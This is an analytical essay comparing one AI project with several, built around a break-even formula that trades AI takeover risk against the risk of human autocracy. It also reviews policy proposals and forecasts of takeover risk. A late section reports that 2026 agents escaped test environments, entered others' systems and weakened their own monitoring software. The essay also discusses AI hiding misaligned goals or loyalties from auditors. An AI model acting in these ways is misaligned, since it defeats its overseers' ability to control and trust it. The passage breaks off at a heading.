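# Break-even conditions for trading power-concentration risk against AI misalignment risk

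## The choice between one AI project and several

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are competing to build the most capable AI. Some researchers and officials want only one organisation to be allowed to train such systems, which they expect would lower the chance that AI escapes human control. Critics expect it would raise the chance that whoever runs the organisation ends up ruling everyone else. Both may be right, in which case the choice depends on how much a single project would reduce the first risk, how much it would increase the second, and how bad each outcome would be.

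### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of work that people do, though definitions vary in how much they require. *An international project to develop AGI*, a proposal from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a demanding definition. It requires AGI to do essentially every economically useful task a person can do, at a lower cost than a person with the relevant skill, however expert. Such a system could also do AI research, so it might help to build a stronger successor, which would help to build a stronger one again. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion, and they call AI far beyond human ability superintelligence. The loop could turn a developer's lead of a few months into a lasting one.

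An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Developers shape a model's goals through training instead of writing them out, so they could end up with a system that behaves well in tests but pursues something else when it gets the chance. *AI takeover* means that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power, whether humanity dies out in the process or survives with no say in what happens next.

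*Human autocracy* means that one person or a small group uses AI to gain lasting, unchecked power over everyone else. The AI does what its controllers want, and the controllers are the danger. Would-be dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. A large enough AI workforce would remove that dependence. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives reasons such a regime could last far longer than past ones. People whose labour has no economic value gain nothing by going on strike. A government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death. If the regime covered the whole world, no foreign rival could bring it down.

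AI takeover and human autocracy are mutually exclusive, because if disobedient AI systems hold all the power, no human holds any. The probability of human autocracy should therefore be conditional: the chance that a small group takes over given that no AI takeover happens.

A *single project* means that only one organisation may do the large-scale training that produces the most capable AI. *Several projects* means that two or more organisations do it, however strictly or loosely governments supervise them. A licensing regime for five companies therefore leaves several projects in place. A single project would remain one even if it let hundreds of firms adapt its finished models and sell the results, because nobody else could train a rival model from scratch.

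### The case on each side

Supporters of a single project argue that it would reduce competitive pressure. Companies that fear losing to a competitor have a reason to cut safety work and release systems early, and a sole developer would have no domestic competitor. It could slow down at the most dangerous moment, when AI passes human level, and Forethought suggests that pauses of a few months each might do a great deal of good then. It could also protect its models better. A model's weights, the numbers that store everything it has learned, fit on portable storage, and a thief who copies them has the model. One organisation with government help has fewer systems to guard than five companies do. Finally, each additional developer could carelessly build a dangerous system, so fewer developers means fewer dangerous attempts.

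Opponents of a single project answer that competition also keeps power from concentrating in one place. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that rival companies employ people with the skill and motive to expose one another's misconduct. Rivals sell their best systems to the public because otherwise a competitor will, whereas a monopolist could keep its best systems to itself. A single project would also work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could, if only because a president has limited attention. Its founders could write checks and balances into its charter, but Hadshar and Davidson think it is easier to go back on a policy than to escape the pressure to survive in a market.

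### Proposals and where they stand

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). Under Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" proposal, a US-led coalition would own one AGI developer and ban all other frontier training on members' territory. The proposal is named after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. In November 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman called on the US government to seize the AI companies under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry, and to pay their owners nothing (Ackerman, 2026, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*).

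Of these, only the Intelsat plan clearly describes a single project. Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* reports that the commission stressed partnerships between government and business and gave no specific investment strategy. A programme of that kind need not stop private companies from training their own models. Nationalised companies could also go on working separately under one owner. Even the Intelsat plan's draft treaty lets a member train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations outside the project if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the model will not gain the ability to automate much of AI research. The plan's author has since become more hesitant, giving more weight to a mild intelligence explosion and to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

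The commission kept promoting its idea after the change of administration, and Axios (2025) interviewed two of its members about it in February 2025. The US government has since taken a different approach. In October 2026 President Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. The force has no budget or legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of the four, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page safety accord with the president that contains no penalties or timeline. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Federal research money has also spread out, with agencies committing over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission,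 which applies AI to science across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

A single project remains a proposal, and state control has organised opponents. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, June 2026) describes calls for central management or public ownership as a reflexive response to every major technology. A sudden scare could still change the politics quickly, which is one reason Forethought gives for working out a good version of a single project in advance.

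### What Hadshar and Davidson concluded

Hadshar and Davidson published their analysis in December 2024 and updated it in March 2025. They call it a rough research note and confine it to Western developers, so China remains a competitor in every case. Their firmest conclusion is that it is very unclear whether centralising would do good or harm, and that readers should not be very confident it would do good. Their best guess is that it would probably do net harm, because of the power it would concentrate.

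The guess depends on a judgement that a single Western project would not reduce takeover risk by much. Regulators could curb much of the racing between Western companies without merging them, and competition sometimes improves safety, since companies inspect each other's products and want to look responsible. Merging them might also prompt China to speed up and to try harder to steal the models. On this view, the extreme concentration of power that centralising would create outweighs its small benefit.

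Hadshar and Davidson list several ways in which their case against a single project could be wrong. One is that the expected harm from AI takeover might outweigh the expected harm from concentrated power. They doubt it, but they say that they have not modelled the trade-off and that they put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Their conclusion depends a good deal on that figure. Someone who puts takeover risk below 10% can expect a single project to reduce it by less than ten percentage points, even if the project worked perfectly. Someone who puts it at 50% could expect a much larger reduction, and so could reach the opposite conclusion while accepting everything else Hadshar and Davidson write.

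However, a high estimate of takeover risk is not enough to settle the choice between one project and several. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026, thinks the present race could easily kill everyone, but it does not recommend a single project. It wants a deal between the United States and China under which companies in several countries make their research public and advance slowly together. It fears both an AI takeover and a small group controlling superintelligence, and it believes such a deal could reduce both risks.

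Two later sources each estimate one of the two risks. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives probabilities of AI takeover from 7% to 75% across five plans. The plans differ mainly in how much effort and time go into safety, so merging developers could account for only part of that range. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), by a forecaster who writes under that pseudonym, gives about a 23% chance of a future controlled by fewer than 25 people. That figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that the alignment problem is solved, so it excludes AI takeover. nonplus acknowledges that it comes from gut estimates and a simple model built on further gut estimates. Neither number can decide the question alone. 80,000 Hours considered both risks together but gave no numbers, concluding that a lack of competition might reduce takeover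 risk, the struggle to become the sole winner might increase it, and the net effect is unclear.

### Putting both outcomes on one scale

Expected value is the usual tool for weighing uncertain outcomes. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $50 has an expected value of $5. Someone who decides by this rule picks the option with the highest expected value.

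The rule needs a common scale for outcomes as different as an AI takeover and a dictatorship. Extinction has the value 0, and a good future in which many people share power has the value 1. Every other outcome is valued by comparison with these two, so an outcome worth 0.6 is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the good future and a 40% chance of extinction. Outcomes worse than extinction have values below 0.

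The remaining value after AI takeover, v_A, is an average over everything that could follow. It can exceed 0 because humans might survive or the AI systems might create something worth having. The remaining value after human autocracy, v_H, is likewise an average over rulers who range from murderous to generous. The loss from an outcome is 1 minus its value, and the *badness ratio*, r, is the loss from human autocracy divided by the loss from AI takeover. A ratio of 1 means the two are equally bad.

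The *standard example* uses round numbers for easy arithmetic. They are illustrations, not estimates. Takeover risk is 20% with several projects (a₀) and 10% with a single project (a₁). Autocracy risk, given no AI takeover, is 10% with several projects (c₀) and 25% with a single project (c₁). A future after AI takeover is worth 0.2 and a future under human autocracy 0.6, so the losses are 0.8 and 0.4 and the badness ratio is 0.5.

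The overall probability of human autocracy, h, is the chance of avoiding AI takeover multiplied by the chance of autocracy after that, or (1 − a)c. With several projects, h is 80% of 10%, or 8%. With a single project, it is 90% of 25%, or 22.5%. A small part of this rise comes from the lower chance of AI takeover, not from monopoly. If c had stayed at 10%, h would still have risen to 9%, because human autocracy can arise only if AI takeover is avoided.

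| Outcome | Value | Probability with several projects | Probability with a single project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 0.2 | 20% | 10% |
| Human autocracy | 0.6 | 8% | 22.5% |
| Neither | 1 | 72% | 67.5% |
| Expected value | | 0.808 | 0.830 |

In the example, the single project has a slightly higher expected value, by 0.022, although it makes the good future less likely (67.5% against 72%). This is because it replaces some AI takeovers with autocracies, which the example treats as half as bad. The example assumes a takeover risk at least twice as high as the misalignment risk Hadshar and Davidson accept, and it simplifies by counting every future without a takeover or an autocracy as fully good. Raising c₁ from 25% to 35%, with everything else unchanged, lowers the single project's expected value to 0.794 and makes several projects the better choice.

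## The break-even formula

In the standard example, a single project is the better arrangement if it raises autocracy risk to 25% and the worse one if it raises it to 35%. The two arrangements are equally good somewhere in between, and a short formula finds that point without a new table of outcomes for every set of numbers. The formula also separates how bad each outcome is from how likely it is, which helps people identify what they disagree about.

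### From expected losses to a rule

Comparing what the arrangements lose is easier than comparing what they keep. Write L_A for the loss from AI takeover (0.8 in the standard example) and L_H for the loss from human autocracy (0.4). An arrangement's expected loss is then:

a × L_A + h × L_H

In the standard example, the expected loss is 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.192 with several projects and 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.225 × 0.4 = 0.170 with a single project. Each loss is 1 minus the arrangement's expected value (0.808 and 0.830), so the arrangement with the smaller loss also has the higher expected value.

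A single project is better when several projects would lose more:

a₀L_A + h₀L_H > a₁L_A + h₁L_H

Collecting the takeover terms on the left and the autocracy terms on the right gives:

(a₀ − a₁)L_A > (h₁ − h₀)L_H

The left bracket is Δa, the takeover risk a single project removes. The right bracket is Δh, the autocracy risk it adds. Dividing both sides by L_A turns L_H / L_A into the badness ratio, r:

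Δa > r × Δh

A single project is better if the takeover risk it removes is greater than r times the autocracy risk it adds. Dividing by L_A is valid as long as L_A is positive, meaning that AI takeover is worse than the good future.

The values v_A and v_H now affect the choice only through r. Someone who thinks a takeover would leave 0.2 of the good future's value and an autocracy 0.6 has an r of 0.5. So does someone who thinks they would leave 0.6 and 0.8. If the two agree on the probabilities, they will make the same choice, although the second expects half the gain from it (0.011 instead of 0.022).

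### Reading the rule both ways

A single project must remove at least r × Δh of takeover risk to justify an increase of Δh in autocracy risk. In the standard example, r is 0.5 and Δh is 14.5 percentage points, so the minimum is 7.25 points. The single project removes 10 points, 2.75 more than the minimum.

Dividing by r instead gives Δa / r, the most autocracy risk a single project may add in return for a given cut in takeover risk. When r is 0.5, cutting takeover risk by 10 points justifies adding up to 20 points of autocracy risk, which would raise the overall probability of autocracy from 8% to 28%. With takeover risk at 10%, that corresponds to a c₁ of 31.1%, the point between 25% and 35% where the answer changes.

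The badness ratio, r, converts takeover risk into autocracy risk. At an r of 0.5, one percentage point of takeover risk is as bad as two points of autocracy risk. At 0.25 it is as bad as four, and at 2 it is as bad as half a point. Because both risks are measured in percentage points, a claim that a single project would halve takeover risk can't be used without an estimate of the initial risk. Halving a 2% risk removes one point, while halving a 40% risk removes twenty.

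The badness ratio decides the matter only when a single project lowers one risk and raises the other, but the rule also covers cases with no such trade-off. In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson allow that centralising could raise takeover risk if it made the race with China worse. Δa would then be negative, and a single project that also added autocracy risk would be the worse choice at every value of r. Forethought's footnotes describe the opposite possibility, to which Hadshar and Davidson give little weight. Several American projects might pull so far ahead of China that the United States dominated the world, whereas a slower single project would leave China with a good deal of power. Centralising would then reduce the concentration of power, and if it also lowered takeover risk, it would be the better choice at every value of r.

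### How avoiding a takeover makes room for autocracy

The two sides of the rule are not independent. Autocracy can arise only if AI takeover is avoided, so changing Δa also changes Δh. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes the resulting tension. A misaligned AGI may disempower humanity, but the operators of an aligned one may use it to do the same. Setting up a dictatorship takes a long plan, which operators cannot carry out with a system they cannot control.

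Every takeover that a single project prevents therefore leaves behind a future in which humans still control AI, and in some of those futures a small group will use it to seize power. Imagine 100 possible futures with the probabilities of the standard example. A single project rescues 10 of the 20 that would have ended in AI takeover, but a quarter of those, 2.5 on average, become autocracies under the new arrangement. In the other 80, the rise in c from 10% to 25% creates another 12 autocracies. Together these make the 14.5 points of Δh:

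Δh = (1 − a₀)(c₁ − c₀) + Δa × c₁

Counting the rescued futures at the old rate of 10% would give the same total, split differently. The formula above is more useful for finding the break-even point because it counts those futures at the rate they would actually face.

A rescue is therefore worth less than L_A on average. In the standard example, it saves the whole loss three times in four and otherwise replaces an AI takeover with a human autocracy. The average saving is (1 − c₁r)L_A, or 0.875 L_A in this example.

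To build this into the rule, replace h with (1 − a)c in the expected loss and divide by L_A. The loss, in units of the loss from AI takeover, becomes:

a + (1 − a)cr

Several projects lose 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.24, and a single project loses 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.2125. The highest takeover risk that a single project can have and still break even is the value of a₁ that makes the two losses equal:

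a₁ + (1 − a₁)c₁r = a₀ + (1 − a₀)c₀r

The left side is the same as c₁r + a₁(1 − c₁r). Subtracting c₁r from both sides and dividing by 1 − c₁r gives:

highest tolerable a₁ = [a₀ + (1 − a₀)c₀r − c₁r] / (1 − c₁r)

With the standard numbers this is (0.24 − 0.125) / 0.875, or 13.1%. A single project would have to remove 6.9 points of takeover risk, slightly less than the 7.25 points that r × Δh gave. The figures differ because the 7.25 uses the value of Δh when a₁ is 10%. If a single project removed less takeover risk, there would also be fewer futures in which AI did not take over and an autocrat could, so Δh would be smaller, at 13.7 points at the break-even. The simple rule is sound for testing one particular set of numbers, but the longer formula should be used to find how far a₁ could rise.

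### The same result as a product

The loss a + (1 − a)cr equals 1 − (1 − a)(1 − cr), so the arrangement with the larger (1 − a)(1 − cr) is better. The first factor is the chance of avoiding AI takeover. The second is the average value of a future without takeover, on a scale where AI takeover is 0 and the good future is 1. Several projects score 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, and a single project scores 0.90 × 0.875 = 0.7875.

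Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) reaches the same structure from a different starting point. It writes the expected value of the long-run future as the chance of surviving this century times the value of the future if we do, plus the chance of not surviving times its value if we do not. Here "not surviving" means getting locked into a future of almost no value, so the second term is close to zero. That leaves the product of two quantities, which Forethought calls Surviving and Flourishing. They correspond to 1 − a and 1 − cr.

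A comparison of two actions then has two terms, which Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* sets out in a footnote. Write P for the probability of avoiding takeover and K for the value of the future if takeover is avoided, with 0 for several projects and 1 for a single project:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the gain from preventing takeovers, using the value that futures without takeover had before the change. The second is the gain or loss from making those futures better or worse. In the standard example, the terms are 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 and 0.90 × (0.875 − 0.95) = −0.0675. Their sum is 0.0275, and multiplying by L_A to return to the original scale gives 0.022 again. A single project raises P but lowers K, so an argument for or against it is incomplete without both effects.

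People are not good at this kind of calculation by instinct. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) examines how people divide resources among several threats to humanity when the aim is to survive all of them. The chance of surviving is a product of probabilities, while most everyday allocation problems involve sums. The study's 2,072 participants responded sensibly to how much spending would lower each risk, but their allocations were more conservative than the best solution. Multiplying instead of adding makes little difference when every risk is small, because the factors are all close to 1, but it makes a large difference at the takeover probabilities that many researchers consider plausible.

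### What the formula gives

The table keeps the standard example's autocracy risks of 10% with several projects and 25% with a single project. Each cell gives the highest takeover risk at which a single project would break even. "None" means that even removing all takeover risk would not be enough.

| Takeover risk with several projects (a₀) | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
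| 5% | 1.2% | none | none | none |
| 20% | 16.8% | 13.1% | 4% | none |
| 50% | 48% | 45.7% | 40% | 20% |

Someone who puts takeover risk at 5% has little reason to accept a single project on these terms. If autocracy is a quarter as bad as takeover, the project must remove about three quarters of the takeover risk to break even. If autocracy is at least half as bad, even removing all of the risk would not be enough. For someone who puts takeover risk at 50%, a project that removed a tenth of it would be worth having if autocracy is half as bad as takeover, and one that removed a fifth would break even if the two are equally bad.

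Part of this is simply that a large risk leaves more to remove. But the required cut, in percentage points, also gets smaller as a₀ rises. Rearranging the formula shows why:

least Δa = r(1 − a₀)(c₁ − c₀) / (1 − c₁r)

When r is 0.5, a single project has to cut takeover risk by at least 8.1 points to break even if a₀ is 5%, which is impossible because there are only 5 points to remove. The minimum cut is 6.9 points if a₀ is 20% and 4.3 points if it is 50%. It shrinks in proportion to 1 − a₀ because a single project's extra autocracy risk does damage only in futures that would have escaped AI takeover anyway, and there are fewer of those when takeover is more likely. Someone pessimistic about alignment therefore has two reasons to favour a single project, because there is more takeover risk to remove and a smaller cut is enough to break even.

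The denominator has the opposite effect. When c₁r is large, rescued futures are worth little, so the project must rescue more of them to make up for the harm it does elsewhere. Ignoring both effects and requiring only that Δa exceed r × (c₁ − c₀) gives a threshold of 7.5 points in every row at an r of 0.5. That is too low when takeover is unlikely and nearly twice the correct threshold when takeover has an even chance. The simpler rule is exact when a₀ equals c₁r, because the two errors then cancel.

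The formula also shows how much the result depends on Hadshar and Davidson's low estimate of misalignment risk. If takeover risk is 10%, the top of their range, and the standard autocracy numbers hold, a single project would have to reduce the risk to 6.4% to break even when r is 0.25, and to 2.3% when r is 0.5. When r is 1, even eliminating the risk would not be enough. A reader who thinks autocracy is half as bad as takeover would therefore need to believe that merging the developers removes more than three quarters of the risk. Hadshar and Davidson expect a far smaller reduction, so these numbers easily support their preference for several projects.

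### When removing all takeover risk is not enough

The "none" cells come from a ceiling on r. The best a single project could do is to bring takeover risk to zero, in which case Δa equals a₀ and Δh equals c₁ − (1 − a₀)c₀. A perfect project still fails if r is above the ratio of the two:

highest r = a₀ / [c₁ − (1 − a₀)c₀]

At a takeover risk of 20%, this is 0.20 / 0.17, or about 1.18. At 5% it is 0.32, and at 50% it is 2.5. Someone who puts takeover risk at 20% and thinks human autocracy is a quarter worse than AI takeover can reject a single project without deciding whether it would be safer. Evidence about racing, security or safety budgets could change that conclusion only if it also changed the estimate of autocracy risk.

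No real project would remove all the risk. The highest r at which an imperfect project breaks even is Δa / Δh, which is the original rule solved for r. If takeover risk is 20%, a single project that halves it breaks even at an r of 0.69, and one that cuts it by a quarter, to 15%, breaks even at 0.38. So even with a takeover risk that high, someone who expects modest safety gains has to regard autocracy as much less bad than takeover before a single project makes sense.

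These ceilings depend on how much autocracy risk the project adds, and they rise quickly as c₁ gets closer to c₀. If a single project had good enough checks on its leaders to keep c₁ at 10%, Δh would equal Δa × c₀, or 1 point in the standard example, and the project would break even at an r of 10.

### When preventing a takeover does harm

When c × r exceeds 1, the average future without AI takeover is worse than AI takeover itself. By definition, a future without takeover is worth 1 − cL_H on average, and a future after takeover is worth 1 − L_A. The first value is lower when cL_H > L_A, and dividing both sides by L_A gives cr > 1.

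With a c₁ of 25%, the threshold is an r of 4. Above it, each AI takeover that a single project prevents makes the expected outcome worse, because one in four prevented takeovers leads to rule by an autocrat who is more than four times as bad as the AI would have been. With several projects and a c₀ of 10%, the threshold is an r of 10.

The ceiling on r rises with a₀, to a maximum of 1 / c₁. Even if AI takeover were certain with several projects, a single project that prevented it entirely would be an improvement only if r were below 4, because above 4 a future without takeover is no longer worth having.

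The formula for the highest tolerable a₁ is misleading in this region because 1 − c₁r is negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality. At a takeover risk of 20% and an r of 5, the formula gives −0.65 / −0.25, or 260%. A single project would be better only if a₁ were above 260%, which is impossible, but the result can be misread as meaning that any takeover risk is tolerable. Anyone who puts the formula in a spreadsheet should check the sign of 1 − c₁r first.

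An r above 4 can arise in two ways. If AI takeover would leave 0.2 of the value of a good future, r reaches 4 only when the average autocracy is worth −2.2, far worse than extinction. If AI takeover would leave 0.9, perhaps because the AI systems turned out to be benevolent or had worthwhile lives of their own, r reaches 4 when the average autocracy is worth 0.6. The limit can therefore apply to someone unusually hopeful about misaligned AI as well as to someone unusually afraid of dictators.

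Forethought's product of Surviving and Flourishing has the same limit, which *The Basic Case for Better Futures* avoids by assuming that Flourishing is positive, so that raising the chance of survival is good. With estimates like Forethought's, the assumption looks safe for moderate values of r. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, the website version of Forethought's note on timelines, puts the chance of avoiding extreme power concentration, given no AI takeover, between 75% and 86.5%, depending on the author and on when AI research becomes fully automated. That implies a c of 13.5% to 25% and a threshold for r between 4 and 7.4. These estimates are not specific to a single project, which could have a higher c and so a lower threshold. If c₁ were 60%, preventing a takeover would do harm once r exceeded 1.7.

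Because r compares averages, a few horrifying examples of human rule do not show that r is above 1. One commenter on the essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* complained that people were reading the title as a claim that human takeover would be worse on average, which "might" does not imply. The commenter recalled that several people who had considered the question had concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

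### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that there are only two bad outcomes, that they cannot both happen, and that each has the same value whichever arrangement leads to it. It also assumes that the right choice is the arrangement with the highest expected value.

Counting every other future as fully good is plainly too generous. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, one author estimates the value of a future without AI takeover at 0.14 to 0.27 and the other at 0.043 to 0.068, where 1 is the best achievable future. The estimates are low because, besides extreme power concentration, they account for pandemics, wars, leaders with poor values, and societies that never work out what a good future would be. Both authors describe the calculation as rough, with simplifications they consider too strong.

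The rule can account for much of this. Suppose the average future with neither takeover nor autocracy is worth m, and that m is the same for both arrangements. Replacing 1 with m throughout gives L_A = m − v_A and L_H = m − v_H, and the derivation still holds with a different r. If m is 0.8 in the standard example, the losses become 0.6 and 0.2 and r falls from 0.5 to 0.33, which strengthens the case for the single project. A lower m moves r further from 1, so it would weaken that case if autocracy were the worse of the two outcomes. If m differs between the arrangements, for example because a monopoly makes ordinary futures poorer or less free without ending in autocracy, the comparison needs an extra term.

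The two outcomes are mutually exclusive by definition, but the processes that lead to them can overlap. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that alignment comes in degrees, so a system might be obedient enough for someone to misuse and still disobedient enough to take over. They also distinguish an AI that shares its controllers' goals now from one that keeps up with those goals as they change. A ruler with the first kind could seize power and lose it to the AI some years later. This counts as an AI takeover in the formula, which depends on who holds power in the end. An estimate of a₁ should therefore include takeovers that begin as human coups. These may be common, since a plotter who trains a system to hide its loyalties from auditors also trains it to deceive people.

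A related mistake is to treat c as the overall probability of autocracy. In the standard example this makes little difference, because c rises by 15 points and h by 14.5. But if takeover risk fell from 50% to 40%, the same rise in c would add only 10 points to h. Using c in place of h would then overstate the added risk of autocracy from a single project by half.

The assumption that values are fixed is the most doubtful of the three. The formula gives autocracy a single average value, v_H, but a dictator who emerges from a government monopoly may differ from one who wins a race between companies. Suppose an autocracy were worth 0.5 if it grew out of a single project and 0.6 if it grew out of several. The single project's expected value would fall from 0.830 to 0.8075, and several projects, at 0.808, would become slightly better. Such a gap is plausible. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference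 between good and bad versions of each arrangement is much greater than the difference between the arrangements. A project whose charter lets its leaders escape all checks would probably make autocracy more likely and the autocrat more likely to be cruel.

The break-even table also holds c₁ fixed while a₁ varies, but there are reasons to expect them to move together. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* argues that futures rescued from catastrophe tend to be worse than average. In its example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and 19% Flourishing, or badly run, with a 38% risk and 1% Flourishing. The averages are 20% risk and 10% Flourishing. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, so the expected Flourishing of the rescued future is only 1.9%. Preventing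 the catastrophe is therefore worth about a fifth of what the averages suggest. Forethought notes one argument in the other direction, based on uncertainty about how much AI can achieve with a given amount of computing, but finds it weaker.

Worlds in which a single project prevents an AI takeover are likely to have careless developers and weak institutions, conditions where autocrats are also more likely to succeed. If 40% of these rescued futures ended in autocracy instead of 25%, each prevented takeover would save, on average, 0.8 of L_A instead of 0.875 at an r of 0.5, and 0.2 instead of 0.5 at an r of 2.

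The break-even a₁ also depends on how the single project prevents takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they make a system follow instructions more precisely, no matter who gives them. A single project that relied on such techniques would lower a₁ but raise c₁. They think other approaches could lower one risk without raising the other, and they recommend robustness, good governance and AI control, which means restricting and monitoring systems that might be misaligned. Two single projects with the same takeover risk could therefore differ a great deal in autocracy risk.

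Uncertainty about c₁ does not by itself make a project worse, because expected loss is linear in c₁. A project that is equally likely to carry a 10% or a 40% autocracy risk is as good as one with a known risk of 25%, provided that takeover risk and r are the same in both cases. This holds only for someone who chooses by expected value. A person who would accept a higher expected loss to avoid the worst result, or who thinks it wrong to gamble with other people's freedom at any odds, could accept every number in the table and still refuse the trade.

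## How much AI-takeover risk a single project could remove

A single project cannot remove more takeover risk than would exist without the project, so a₀ is the upper limit on Δa. Nobody has measured a₀. Researchers instead ask people for estimates, which range from zero to almost 100%, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

### Estimates of takeover risk

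The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the latest answers from a standing panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, and Gizmodo covered the result in *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, polled attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers.

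Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have answered several related questions, including *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (Metaculus, 2024), one about extinction soon after AGI (will_aldred, 2024), and one about extinction from any cause (jzima, 2017). The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) quote another Metaculus figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*.

| Source | Who answered, and when | Event | Estimate |
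|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Summit poll | 59 attendees, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI Impacts | AI researchers, autumn 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
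| Metaculus | 230 forecasters, July 2025 | The world of 2050 is a "Paperclipalypse", in which AI has destroyed humanity | 16.5% |
| will_aldred | 142 forecasters, October 2025 | Humans are extinct five years after AGI | 2% |
| jzima | Metaculus forecasters, November 2025 | Humans are extinct by 2100, from any cause | 1% |
| Growiec and Prettner | Metaculus forecasters, February 2025 | AI makes humans extinct, or nearly so, by 2100 | About 8% |

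These events all differ from AI takeover. Extinction is narrower, because people could survive a takeover. Greenblatt guesses that extinction would follow about a quarter of takeovers, so by that guess a 2% chance of extinction implies an 8% chance of takeover. The summit's event is broader. It isn't limited to AI, and disempowerment might include a permanent human dictatorship, which belongs under autocracy risk here. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might still leave a future worth having.

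Small changes in wording also change the answers. AI Impacts asked some of the researchers it surveyed a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment that results from human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the figure for AI advances in general, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely. Metaculus forecasts are also inconsistent, since a 16.5% chance that AI destroys humanity by 2050 is incompatible with a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. Different people answered each question, and forecasters have little reason to predict extinction accurately, because nobody would be left to reward them. Growiec and Prettner repeat this caveat about incentives, which suggests that the lowest Metaculus figures are too low.

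The choice of respondents also matters, because people who go to a summit on existential risk mostly believe that the risk is large. Nine of the 59 put it at 70% or more. Critics of the AI Impacts survey instead complained that it lent scientific weight to speculation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' view that attention to distant catastrophes distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

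Individual researchers disagree even more. Growiec and Prettner list Yann LeCun at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100%. They put Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who each run an AI company, at roughly 10–25%. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a chart of many such figures, cautions that the figures differ in what counts as doom, over what period and under what conditions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gives a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years.

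The expert panel's 10% estimate is more relevant to this choice than its 2% because it is conditional on AI that can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work, which the case for a single project also assumes. Even the 10% leaves out takeovers that kill few people. A reader with no strong view could reasonably use an a₀ between 10% and 50%. Hadshar and Davidson accept a figure below 10%, just under that range.

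### Misbehaving agents in 2026

Most of these estimates are based on argument, because until recently no AI system could do much damage by disobeying. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI also described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the software monitoring them.

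None of these agents tried to seize lasting power, and simple over-persistence at an assigned task might explain much of what they did. But the incidents show that the leading developers cannot reliably keep their agents within limits, which is a reason to doubt estimates of a₀ near zero. They provide less evidence about Δa. If agents from two competing companies fail in similar ways, the cause may be training methods that both companies use, and a single project would probably use them too.

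Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why developers couldn't keep fixing such failures as they appear, as OpenAI presumably would after an incident that year involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He answered that the dangerous failures may be hidden. A capable system that realises its goals differ from its developers' could hide this until it no longer needs to. Visible incidents are therefore weak evidence about takeover in either direction. Developers can learn from them, and a system that never misbehaves in public may still be dangerous.

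### Fewer attempts

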